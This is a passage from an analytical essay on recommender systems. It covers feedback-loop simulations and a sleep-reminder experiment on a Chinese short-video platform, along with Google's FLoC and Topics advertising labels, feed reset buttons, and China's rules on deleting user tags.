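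The experimental recommenders also had almost no memory. The YouTube copy responded only to the last video, and the news recommender to a handful of articles and one set of survey answers. Neither built up months of records, so the experiments provide little evidence about entrenchment.

As Liu and colleagues report, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real YouTube users, then had some of the accounts switch to moderate content. YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the extremist part of the history, so at least one large service re-estimates its users when their behaviour changes. But the accounts switched because the researchers programmed them to. A real viewer who sees little moderate content may never switch, just as most people kept to their first choice when the table-carrying robot went along with it.

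Field experiments on live platforms last longer but change more things at once. Ludwig and colleagues discuss one by Guess and colleagues (2023), who removed algorithmic ranking from the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users during the 2020 American election. Polarisation didn't change, but the unranked feeds contained more hate speech and untrustworthy news as well as more variety, and the effects of these could have cancelled each other out. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards more balanced news viewing. Their viewing became more balanced, but there was no detectable effect on their attitudes.

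Most of these experiments measure opinions, but a shop or a music service is more concerned with variety. Randomised experiments on variety have had mixed results. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee and Hosanagar's experiment in an online shop, where recommendations broadened what individuals bought but concentrated overall sales on fewer products. It also cites a field experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that recommendations can make listening less varied.

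### Two simulations that seem to disagree

Barlacchi and colleagues have tried to explain such conflicts with simulations based on real purchases and listening records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), the feedback loop makes individual consumption more varied, but in the 2026 paper, which uses nearly the same simulation, individual variety falls month after month.

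Both simulations work like this:

1. On each simulated day, the same users are active as in the real records, and each chooses the same number of items as they really did.
2. For each item, the user follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and picks from a list of 20 suggestions.
3. Otherwise the user picks independently from a set of candidates. Of these, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to the user.
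4. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the choices made so far, or on a recent part of them. The simulation runs for 24 months.

The 2025 simulation used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. Barlacchi and colleagues compared the final results at adoption rates from 0 to 100%. As adoption rose, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means people spread their purchases more evenly. People with few purchases hardly changed, at least with the two recommenders for which the paper gives a breakdown. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the recommenders had too little data on them to be of much use.

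The 2026 simulation used data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. In the final results, consumption was again more even at higher adoption rates, strongly for music and weakly for shopping. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation from month to month, the Gini coefficient rose throughout at every adoption rate, meaning that consumption became less even over time.

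Invented numbers show how both results can be true:

| Share of choices that follow recommendations | Gini after month 1 | Gini after month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper compares the two rows in the last column, where heavier use of recommendations goes with more even consumption. Within both rows, consumption becomes less even over time, which is the comparison the 2026 paper makes.

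The 2026 paper calls the apparent gain in variety illusory and concludes that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the effect of recommendations is the difference between the rows, while the change along a row includes everything else that happens over two years. Consumption also became less even at an adoption rate of zero, where no simulated user followed any recommendations, so the users' own habits must have caused that change. Two-fifths of their candidates were past favourites, and the rule for choosing among candidates gave more weight to popular items the more uneven a user's past consumption was. The simulation therefore agrees with the MovieLens finding that people narrow without a recommender, but partly because its designers assumed that they would.

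The Gini coefficient may also exaggerate the trend. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate it over the items in each person's history, so it measures how evenly someone spreads their attention, not how many things they try. Suppose a listener plays one favourite artist five times a month and also tries five new artists, once each. After one month the coefficient is 0.33. After two months the favourite has ten plays and ten other artists have one each, which gives 0.41. After a year it is 0.48. The listener has behaved the same way every month and discovered 60 artists, but the rising coefficient would be read as a steady loss of variety. If the coefficients in the simulation come from accumulated histories, as the definition implies, this effect accounts for some of the rise.

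A low Gini coefficient can also mislead. Someone who plays only one artist has a coefficient of zero, the score for perfectly even consumption. On Last.fm, one of the recommenders lowered the coefficient but introduced people to little that was new to them. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that these users were redistributing their attention among artists they already knew.

Whether personalisation makes people more alike depends on the algorithm. In the 2025 simulation, full adoption more than doubled the similarity between people's purchases with LightGCN but reduced it by a third with NeuMF. Barlacchi and colleagues also expect the frequency of retraining to make a difference, but they retrained every month and left this question for later work.

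### The users who disappear from the data

People who quit a service leave no further records, which can make a population seem to change when no individual has. Suppose half of a service's 200 users watch five topics a month and the other half watch 15, for an average of ten. If 60 of the narrower viewers leave, the average among those who remain is 12.1, and the service seems to have broadened its users' tastes. If the broader viewers had left instead, it would seem to have narrowed them.

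The MovieLens and Taobao studies avoid this error by comparing the same people's first and last blocks, but this works only for people who stayed long enough to have both. If recommendations become so repetitive that people leave, the comparison will omit the users who were affected most and underestimate the narrowing.

On Taobao, the requirement of at least three blocks of activity also excluded far more ignorers than followers. For the comparison of recommended items, it kept 5,507 of the 6,183 followers (89%) but only 1,910 of the 6,979 ignorers (27%). The ignorers who remained had kept scrolling through recommendations for months while rarely clicking on them. They may have little in common with typical ignorers, who presumably stop looking at recommendations.

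The simulations have the same problem. The 2025 version includes only people who bought something in every month of the simulated period, and the 2026 version includes only people who were active in at least three months of each year. Poor recommendations cannot make anyone leave during a simulation, because it copies users' activity from the real records.

Wrong assignments can also go unnoticed because the misassigned users quit. In a hypothetical sport segment of 1,000 people, 800 prefer sport and 200 prefer cooking. If a tenth of the sport fans and half of the cooking fans leave within a year, 720 sport fans and 100 cooking fans remain. The share of correct assignments has risen from 80% to 88%, although the service hasn't re-estimated or re-assigned anyone. Clicks per user have probably risen too. A manager looking at current users would see the segment appear to improve every month.

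The remedy is to assign treatments at random and count everyone, including those who leave. A service could randomly choose some users for re-estimation or more varied recommendations, leave the others as they are, and compare how many in each group remain a year later and what they watch. Large services routinely run randomised experiments on their users. One such experiment, which sent sleep reminders to users of a video service, also changed what the service inferred about the recipients.

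## A sleep-reminder campaign that changed a video service's estimates of its users

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to bed earlier. Twenty-eight actors, singers and other celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform made these videos more likely to appear in the feeds of a random tenth of its users. Those users then spent more time on the app at night than everyone else, and the difference was still there eight weeks after the campaign.

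Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the campaign produced data that corrected the recommender's estimates of what these users liked. If so, very little exploration can overturn an entrenched estimate, and the correction can leave the user worse off. The evidence that use rose is strong, but the evidence that better estimates caused the rise is weaker.

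### At most one boosted video per person

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, which takes 1.8 hours. The recommender represents each user's tastes as an embedding. It scores candidate videos using the embedding and circumstances such as the time of day, then sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores.

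From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus, *b*, to the score of every sleep reminder for users in the treatment group. The bonus applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed. Each treated user therefore saw at most one boosted video, and might see none, because a reminder could still score too low to be shown. The other 90% of users kept the normal ranking, in which a reminder occasionally scored high enough to appear without the bonus.

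Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. Among these users, a reminder appeared for almost the same share of the treatment and control groups (1.9% and 1.8%), and both groups spent almost the same time on the app, as one would expect if the boost worked only at night.

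### How much use rose, and for how long

During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's. Total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day for a typical user. These figures are averages over the whole treatment group, more than four-fifths of which never got a reminder. Dividing by the difference in exposure between the groups gives an estimated 93% rise in late-night use among people who got a reminder because of the boost.

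That percentage compares the extra time with the average user's late-night use, counting the third of users who had none. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 60%. The people who saw a reminder presumably used the service late at night more than the average remaining user, so the increase relative to their own habits was probably below 60%.

The platform removed the boost after the campaign, but the groups still differed:

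| Treatment group compared with control group | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +4.8% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not detectable |

The campaign-week figures are slightly lower here because they come from weekly rather than daily data. The weekly data are also more reliable for estimating chance error, since the daily analysis counts eight days from one person as eight people. In the weekly data, the rise in late-night use is far too large to be due to chance in any of the nine weeks, but the rise in total use after the campaign is only just distinguishable from chance.

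### The inaction zone

To explain how one video could have such an effect, Luo and colleagues describe a trap that the recommender may have been in beforehand:

1. The service underestimates how much a group of users would like celebrity content, so it shows them little of it.
2. The users have few chances to react to such content, so their behaviour contains little evidence about it.
3. The evidence moves the service's estimate slightly. But changing the recommendations has a cost, such as retraining or engineering work, so the service changes them only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.
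4. The estimate stays within the threshold, and the service goes on showing little celebrity content.

The *inaction zone* is the range of estimates too close to the current one to justify a change. In the paper's model, the service changes its recommendations only if

ω × |θ − *m*| > Δ.

Here θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit the users best, *m* is the service's current estimate of θ, which is also the share it shows, and Δ is the threshold. The weight ω is the new evidence as a fraction of all evidence.

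Suppose the best share of celebrity content is 50%, the service's estimate is 10%, and the threshold is 10 percentage points. The old estimate rests on nine units of evidence and ordinary use adds one, so ω is 1/10. The estimate would move a tenth of the 40-point gap, to 14%. This is within the threshold, so the service still shows 10%. Now suppose a campaign puts more celebrity content in the feed and yields six units of evidence instead of one. Then ω is 6/15, and the estimate moves 16 points, to 26%. This is outside the inaction zone, so the service keeps showing 26% after the campaign ends. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. The recommender's own policy would not have shown these videos, but an outside campaign that wasn't designed to find out what people liked put them in the feed, and the recommender could use the reactions.

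The model covers only one round of ordinary use. If the service in this example accumulated evidence across rounds, it would have four new units after four rounds. Its estimate would have moved by 4/13 of the gap, or about 12 points, and the service would leave the inaction zone without any campaign. The service can stay trapped only if it discards small changes or if ordinary use produces no evidence at all.

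The second possibility needs no threshold. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study algorithms that always choose whatever looks best on current data and never explore. They prove that such an algorithm has some chance, though perhaps a very small one, of choosing an inferior option forever if there is a *decoy*. A decoy is a wrong description of the user that makes the inferior option look best and still predicts that option's results correctly. For the cooking fan who sees only sport, one decoy is a person who likes sport exactly as much but dislikes cooking. Slivkins and colleagues also find that varied circumstances can sometimes keep the algorithm from getting stuck, by leading it to try different options even without deliberate exploration.

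### What the logs show about the recommender

Luo and colleagues could see which videos the platform recommended and which people played. They did not observe the embeddings changing, and they say the threshold in their model isn't directly measurable. They inferred from the logs that the recommender revised its estimates and that this kept people on the app.

The paper's main evidence is a lasting change in the mix of videos in the feed. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain share. The share of games rose by 3.9% of its original level during the campaign and by the same amount in the eight weeks afterwards. Anime and sport also gained, while books, cars and news lost. This pattern would be expected if the recommender's estimates of these users' interest in celebrity entertainment and related content had risen.

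But celebrity entertainment gained much less than games. Its share rose by 1.5% during the campaign and by only 0.6% afterwards. In those eight weeks, the treatment group's feeds contained about 1.2 more gaming videos a day and one more celebrity video every five or six days.

The time of day could also explain the change. If feeds at 2 a.m. contain more games and anime than feeds at noon, anything that kept people up later would change their daily mix in this way, even if the recommender's estimates of them stayed the same. The published comparison uses daily totals. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate the explanations.

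The results by earlier exposure are also inconclusive. Luo and colleagues divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them in the week before the campaign. They expected the middle of the range to change most, because the recommender had some evidence of those users' interest but its estimates were still uncertain. The celebrity share did rise most in the second and third fifths from the top, by 1.1% and 1.7%, compared with 0.6% in the two lowest fifths and no change in the highest. But even the increases in the second and third fifths amount to only about one extra celebrity video every nine days, and the differences between the fifths are not statistically significant. Their expectation also doesn't follow from the model, in which the largest errors should lead to the largest changes. Users whom the service had wrongly classed as uninterested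 would be in the lowest fifth.

### Can one reaction change a feed?

The model describes a group of users whose reactions the service pools. A tenth of the platform's users is tens of millions of people, so the campaign must have produced many reactions to celebrity videos. But if the recommender had applied what it learned from those reactions to everyone, the control group's feeds would have changed too, and the comparison would not have shown the effect. The measured difference must come from something specific to each treated person, and the campaign gave each of them at most one extra video.

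A single reaction could conceivably be enough if it starts a chain in which someone watches a celebrity video, gets a similar one, watches that too, and so on. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) gives some support for this from another service. In its simulations, differences of 3 to 60 seconds in how long simulated users watched a video led to large and persistent differences in what YouTube recommended next. YouTube's recommendations responded less to interest in narrow topics than in broad ones.

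Some of the pooled learning probably reached the control group. Luo and colleagues didn't measure this spillover, but they give reasons to think it was small. Only 10% of users were in the treatment group, the platform updates its models in batches, and a person's embedding depends mostly on that person's own history. Any spillover would make the groups more alike, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds. Spillover could also account for part of the decline over the eight weeks, if control users' feeds were gradually becoming more like those of treated users.

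### Explanations that don't involve the recommender

If people found the reminders novel, that could explain why late-night use rose most in the campaign week and why half the effect had gone a week later, but it is hard to see how one clip could still be a novelty after two months.

The reminders didn't work by direct persuasion on average, since persuaded viewers would have gone to bed. They may have persuaded a few. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

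Reminders can also improve people's opinion of the company that sends them. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) summarises Newman and Galvan's study of TikTok's break reminders and time limits. Users who were less sceptical of advertising thought TikTok more authentic for offering these tools, and then opened it more often and used it for longer. More sceptical users mostly ignored the reminders.

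Luo and colleagues argue against this kind of goodwill effect because the treatment group didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select. But the weekly data are compatible with live viewing rising by up to about 3% during the campaign. Total use rose by 2.1%, and a general increase of that size could have gone undetected.

The celebrities themselves might have worked as advertising. A viewer who enjoyed seeing a favourite actor might have become keener on celebrity videos, whatever the recommender did. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the platform offered from what people did with it:

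videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

If advertising explained the change, people's readiness to watch recommended videos should have risen most for celebrity content and related categories. It rose slightly for nearly all categories, and the rise wasn't clearly larger for those close to celebrity content. The number of videos recommended did rise more for those categories. The published p-values imply that closeness to celebrity content had a correlation of about 0.54 with what the platform recommended and 0.20 with people's readiness to watch it. With only 38 categories, chance could produce a gap of that size, so the test is evidence against the advertising explanation but doesn't rule it out.

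Habit seems the most serious rival explanation. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment in which they paid American adults to use social media less for three weeks. Use fell by 39% during the payments and was still 8% lower six weeks after they stopped. A temporary change in use can therefore fade slowly, much as the effect of the sleep campaign did. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's existing viewing patterns, whereas the mix of categories changed. But staying up later is also a habit, and it could change the mix by itself if night-time feeds differ from daytime ones. The American experiment doesn't completely isolate habit, because the apps' recommenders also collected less data from people who used the apps less.

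A more direct test would show the reminders to two random groups and exclude one group's reactions from the recommender's training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the other group, the recommender's learning would be the cause. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that a very small, temporary change to the ranking raised late-night use for at least two months, and that the recommender's learning is a plausible part of the reason.

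### Forced exploration on purpose

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use campaigns like this one deliberately, to find tastes their recommenders have missed. The Chinese shopping app Dewu tried something similar by adding a source of recommendations based on interests that a language model inferred from people's recent searches. According to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), measures of novelty rose by nearly 5% in a test on a tenth of the app's users, and its other sources of recommendations quickly picked up the new interests. Searches are useful here because people can type in things the feed never showed them.

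In *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), engineers at Taobao report that people discover little when a feed simply boosts unfamiliar content, because ranking models overrate items they have little data on and the boosted items tend to be poor choices. They instead collected items that the recommender had scored highly over 30 days but never shown, and added them to the feed. People discovered 3.5% more categories and watched 2.6% more videos to the end.

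This method is safer because it relies on the recommender's existing scores, but that also means it can't correct scores that are badly wrong. A cooking video that scores low for someone in the sport segment would never be among the candidates. The platform, by contrast, promoted the sleep reminders regardless of what their scores implied about the user's tastes. The reminders also came from well-known people, half of whom had more than a million followers, so promoting them was much less risky than promoting an obscure video.

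### Better estimates and later nights

If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign made the recommender's estimates more accurate, which increased the late-night use the campaign was meant to reduce. Their model can't show whether people were better off, because it assumes that people watch more when the feed matches their tastes more closely. A user who is well served therefore looks the same as one who can't put the phone down. The experiment didn't measure sleep or satisfaction.

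*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. When a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective side decides whether to stop only when a video lacks that appeal. A feed can therefore lengthen sessions by offering videos that the user values on reflection, or by leaving fewer moments at which the user might stop. Viewing time rises in both cases, so a service that infers tastes from it will conclude in both cases that the user likes the videos.

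Many people use these apps more than they would like. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the social media use in their sample, or 48 minutes a day. When they offered people a tool for limiting their own use, 89% took it up. Watching short videos late at night also seems to reduce some people's sleep. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) followed the phone use of nearly 7,000 Americans before and after they joined TikTok. The heaviest tenth of users went to bed about 12 minutes later each night and slept about 35 minutes less a week, according to the Foster School of Business's *We’ve Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There’s Proof*. Light users showed no effect. The study inferred sleep from the longest period each day that the phone's screen was off.

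It doesn't follow that people would be better off with a recommender that knew less about them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than lists of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Two experiments on short-video apps had mixed results when people switched personalisation off:

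- On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, researchers paid people to do without it for four weeks. They used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently, according to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022). But people whom the researchers paid to give up Douyin altogether reported worse mental health.
- In a two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, found that switching it off reduced problematic use of TikTok but had no measurable effect on mental health.

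Regulators have begun to object to feeds that follow people's behaviour too closely. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published in November 2026, raises the concern that someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. In such a case, acting on the recommender's estimate may do harm even if the estimate is accurate.

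*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), from February, also criticises TikTok's screen-time tools as too easy to dismiss and calls for effective breaks, including at night. The Chinese campaign points to a further weakness in reminders shown as videos in the feed, since they can become training data for the system whose effects they are supposed to limit. A platform could avoid this by showing the reminder outside the feed, or by ignoring people's reactions to it when estimating their tastes.

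## Weekly interest groups in Chrome and reset buttons in social media

Any correction the sleep reminders made to the platform's estimates of its users was accidental, but other products re-estimate people deliberately. Google built two systems for its Chrome browser that gave people new advertising labels every week, whether or not the old ones seemed wrong. Instagram and TikTok let users choose when to reset their recommendations by pressing a button.

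Weekly labels gave mistakes little time to take hold, but in Google's first system they changed so much that the sequence from a few weeks could identify a person's browser. A reset button leaves feeds alone for people they already suit, but it helps only those who notice a problem, and no one has published a measurement of how long its effect lasts.

### A new group every week

Advertisers have long followed people around the web with third-party cookies. An advertising company stores an identifying number in a visitor's browser, then reads it on every other site that runs the company's code. In 2020 Google proposed replacing this with FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts), which would tell advertisers only which group, or cohort, a browser belonged to.

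Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, describe the version that Google tested on millions of Chrome users in 2021:

1. The browser lists the websites it visited in the past seven days. One visit to a site counts as much as fifty.
2. A formula called SimHash turns the list into a string of zeros and ones. Similar lists tend to produce the same string.
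3. A Google server sorts the strings into cohorts of at least 2,000 browsers, and each browser looks up its own cohort.
4. Websites and the advertising companies on them can ask the browser for its cohort's number.

The trial produced 33,872 cohorts. Google blocked about 2.3% of them because their members visited sensitive sites, such as medical or religious ones, unusually often. Google had not decided how often browsers would recalculate their cohorts, but Berke and Calacci assume they would do so weekly.

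FLoC assigned people to cohorts using only the past week of browsing, so someone who stopped visiting sport websites would soon leave a cohort of sport fans. The feedback between label and behaviour was also weaker than on a video service. A cohort affected which ads people saw, but the browser worked it out from the websites they visited, and people reach most websites without clicking on an ad. A cooking fan in a sport cohort could have visited cooking websites as easily as before.

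### How a few labels can identify a browser

Thousands of browsers share a single cohort number, but a browser's sequence of cohort numbers can be unique. In an example that Berke and Calacci adapted from one by researchers at Mozilla, the system divides six devices into two cohorts of three each week. After two weeks, only one device has been in cohort 1 both times, and only one has been in cohort 2 both times. After three weeks, all six devices have different histories.

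A tracking company could use Chrome's weekly interest groups to follow people without third-party cookies. It would record the cohort number each visitor's browser sent to each site every week. If it found the same rare sequence of numbers on a news site and an online shop, the two visitors would probably be the same person.

To measure the risk, Berke and Calacci ran FLoC on a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices. They split the records into 305,312 four-week samples and calculated a cohort for each week. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence of cohorts after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four. Adding the user's home state, as a stand-in for other details that a browser reveals, made even more of them identifiable.

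These figures probably understate the risk, because the small sample produced only about 100 cohorts a week. Google's trial had 33,872 cohorts, which allows about 1.15 billion different two-week sequences. Berke and Calacci estimate that the trial included more than 100 million devices, so many devices might have had a unique sequence after two weeks.

The result also shows that the cohorts were unstable. Devices that stayed in the same cohort for all four weeks would have shared their sequence with each other, so they can't have made up more than about 5% of the samples. People's interests presumably don't change that quickly, so much of the movement probably came from the method, which used only one week of browsing and divided similar people at sharp boundaries. FLoC moved nearly everyone within a month, including people whose tastes had stayed the same, whereas a permanent segment can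 keep someone in the wrong group for years.

Larger cohorts would reduce the privacy risk, because fewer labels allow fewer combinations, but they would also describe each member less accurately. Less frequent updates would also reduce the risk, but mistakes would stay in place for longer. The risk arises only if outsiders can see the labels. Deezer can move a listener to another segment every day without helping any other company to recognise that person.

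Berke and Calacci also tested whether cohorts revealed people's race or income. Browsing habits differed clearly between racial and income groups, but the cohorts separated those groups no more than chance would.

### Why Google replaced FLoC

Google dropped FLoC in January 2022. Its announcement, *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*, credits the trial and outside feedback for the replacement's design but doesn't say what had gone wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google kills FLoC, introduces Topics API as its next-gen targeting tech* lists a lack of adoption, industry resistance and regulatory issues. No other browser had adopted FLoC, and *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, had warned that companies could use cohort numbers for tracking.

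Berke and Calacci note that Google offered little explanation and no analysis of the trial. The main public figure on FLoC's usefulness comes from a Google experiment. According to Mozilla's summary, Google reported that advertisers got 95% as many conversions, such as purchases, per dollar spent as they did with tracking cookies. This measures advertisers' returns and doesn't show whether people got ads that suited them better when their label changed every week.

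### Topics: several interests, kept for three weeks

The replacement, Topics, used readable interests such as "Fitness" instead of numbered groups. According to Google's *Topics API for Web*, the browser matches the names of visited websites to topics on a list that people have checked for sensitive subjects. Once a week it works out the user's top five topics. When an advertising company's code asks for the user's interests, the browser returns up to three topics, one for each of the last three weeks. It picks each one at random from that week's top five, but 5% of the time it picks from the whole list. Each user's weeks begin at a randomly chosen time.

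A mistaken topic disappears after three weeks unless new browsing renews it. The three-week limit also makes Topics steadier than FLoC, because one unusual week affects only one of the three topics.

Picking at random from the top five gives smaller interests a chance. Suppose someone visits sport websites far more often than cooking websites, but cooking is still among their top five topics. A system that used only the top topic would never show this person a cooking ad. Under Topics, a given website has a 0.95 × 1/5 = 19% chance of receiving cooking as the topic for any one week. If cooking stays in the top five, the chance that it is among the three topics returned is 1 − 0.81³, or 47%. The fifth topic has the same chance of being picked as the first, so a small lead for sport can't grow until it excludes the other topics.

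The 5% chance of a random topic is meant to protect privacy, by ensuring that every topic has some users and that seeing a topic never proves that the user is interested in it. It would be very weak as exploration. The original list had 349 topics, so a particular topic from outside someone's top five would come up on a given website about once in 7,000 weeks. The browser also ignores how people react to the resulting ads, unless they go on to visit a website that counts towards their topics.

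Staggering the weeks does not affect how long a label lasts. It presumably makes it harder for outsiders to line up the changes in different users' topics.

Two other rules could keep the browser's picture of someone one-sided, however often the browser updated it. Google first divides topics into two classes by how useful advertisers find them, then ranks them by frequency only within each class. A person's favourite topic can therefore miss the top five because five topics that advertisers find more useful come first, and the weekly recalculation repeats this bias.

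Under the other rule, an advertising company receives a topic only if its code was present when the user visited a website on that topic in the last three weeks. This protects privacy, but a company whose code runs only on sport websites will not learn that a user is interested in cooking.

### The remaining privacy risk, and the end of Topics

Topics made tracking harder by usually giving different websites different answers. If two sites each requested a topic for the same user in the same week, there was about an 18% chance that both would get the same one from the user's top five, so the sequence of topics recorded on one site would rarely match the sequence on the other.

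A user with stable interests still reveals them gradually. If their top five topics never change, a company that can observe all five will have seen 4.4 of them on average after ten weeks on one site. There are about 42 billion possible sets of five topics, so an unusual set can help to identify someone. Stable interests could therefore expose people under the Topics API, unlike FLoC, which exposed them through changes in their labels.

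Google acknowledged part of this in the *Early design review for the Topics API* (2022), a discussion with W3C, the web standards body. Google's engineers wrote that logging topics over time still increased what a company knew about a user, and that they had limited this as far as they thought possible. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies in which researchers used topics collected over time to re-identify users with some probability.

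Google has since abandoned Topics as well. It had planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome but decided to keep them, which left advertisers little reason to switch. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced in October that Google would retire Topics and several related tools, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value.

Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. In the last week, about 17% of the sites on which their crawler could accept cookies used Topics. By then, only 41 of the 265 companies registered for the restricted tools were using any of Google's new advertising and privacy tools.

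In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Xiao (2025) set out the schedule for removing Topics from Chrome. Google marked Topics as obsolete in version 144, released in January 2026. By June, its use had fallen from 13% of page loads to 4.9%. Xiao then proposed removing the related settings and rejecting all requests for topics in version 150, then deleting the underlying code in version 152.

Both systems therefore failed for reasons other than how well weekly re-assignment served people. The published studies cover privacy and adoption, and there is no public evidence on whether weekly labels made advertising less repetitive or corrected mistaken profiles sooner.

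### What a reset button clears

Instagram began testing its reset in November 2024. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset*, it clears recommended content from the Explore page, Reels (short videos) and the main feed. Recommendations then become personalised again as the user interacts with new posts. Instagram also invites users to review the accounts they follow and unfollow any they no longer want.

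Instagram's reset doesn't delete the user's data or change how the company serves ads, as Morris (2024) reported in *Instagram feed filled with junk?*. It also keeps the accounts the user follows unless the user removes them. Someone who followed twenty football accounts while Instagram was recommending football will still follow them after the reset, and interacting with their posts can lead Instagram to recommend football again.

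TechPP (2025) quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warning that a reset will make the app "much less interesting at first" because the service will act as if it knew nothing about the user. SlashGear's *How To Reset Your Instagram Recommendations (And Why You Might Want To)* adds that users can't undo the reset and that, by the journalist's estimate, the feed may take days or even weeks to adjust.

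TikTok calls its version a refresh. Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, wrote that it shows people a feed as if they had just signed up. Netsafe's leaflet for parents, *Control your scroll*, goes further and says users can "completely reset" the feed.

Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms, disagrees and thinks that only a new account gives people a true fresh start. In a Mozilla Foundation article, Romano says that refreshing deletes nothing from TikTok's servers, and that the feed offers new subjects for a while but may then "come back to the old stuff you used to like". This is an expert's opinion, and the article reports no test of it.

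Snapchat's reset is also partial. According to Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, it clears most of the signals behind the public feeds, so people may still see creators they have followed.

Even a complete reset would only return the service to what it knew on the user's first day. A cooking fan would again face a one in four risk of a misleading start, whether the service had wrongly placed them in the sport segment or correctly placed them in the cooking segment. A reset is therefore a reasonable gamble for people with good reason to think their feed is wrong, but regularly resetting everyone would replace many good assignments with bad ones.

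People also have to know that something is wrong before they will use a reset. A viewer who is tired of football can press the button, but one who has never seen a cooking video on the service may not realise what is missing. Clearing the data also doesn't restore someone's old tastes, so if months of sport videos have changed what they like, the service will find the new taste again after the reset. Deleting a chatbot's stored memories has a similar limit.

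### Deleting a single label in China

A full reset throws away good information along with the bad, but Chinese law gives people a more selective option. Article 17 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, requires services to let users choose or delete the "user tags" behind their personalised recommendations. Services must also offer either recommendations that don't target the individual or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides a translation.

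Someone in a sport segment could in principle delete the "sport" tag and keep the rest of the profile. But Article 17 doesn't require the service to delete the viewing history from which it inferred the tag, or forbid it from inferring the same tag again. Many recommenders also represent tastes as embeddings, which a readable tag may describe only roughly. Deleting the tag would then change little unless the service also adjusted the embedding. The rules also don't set an expiry date for tags, so an old one can stay until the user finds and deletes it.

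Unless another law sets a penalty, a service that breaks Article 17 gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, it is fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large platform, but the authorities can also temporarily suspend its updates.

In November 2024, Chinese regulators began a campaign against algorithmic problems that included "information cocoons", their term for feeds that narrow around what people already like. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025) describes some of the results. Douyin added a tool that shows people what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, added a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili also changed their features.

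Showing people their recent viewing may help them notice that their feed has narrowed, and a button for exploring gives them something new to react to. Both tools still depend on people using them.

An official at the regulator conceded in May 2025 that problems remained, including ineffective use of the features and poor recommendations. No public figures show how many people use the new tools or whether their feeds stay more varied afterwards.

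### How quickly a feed returns to an old interest

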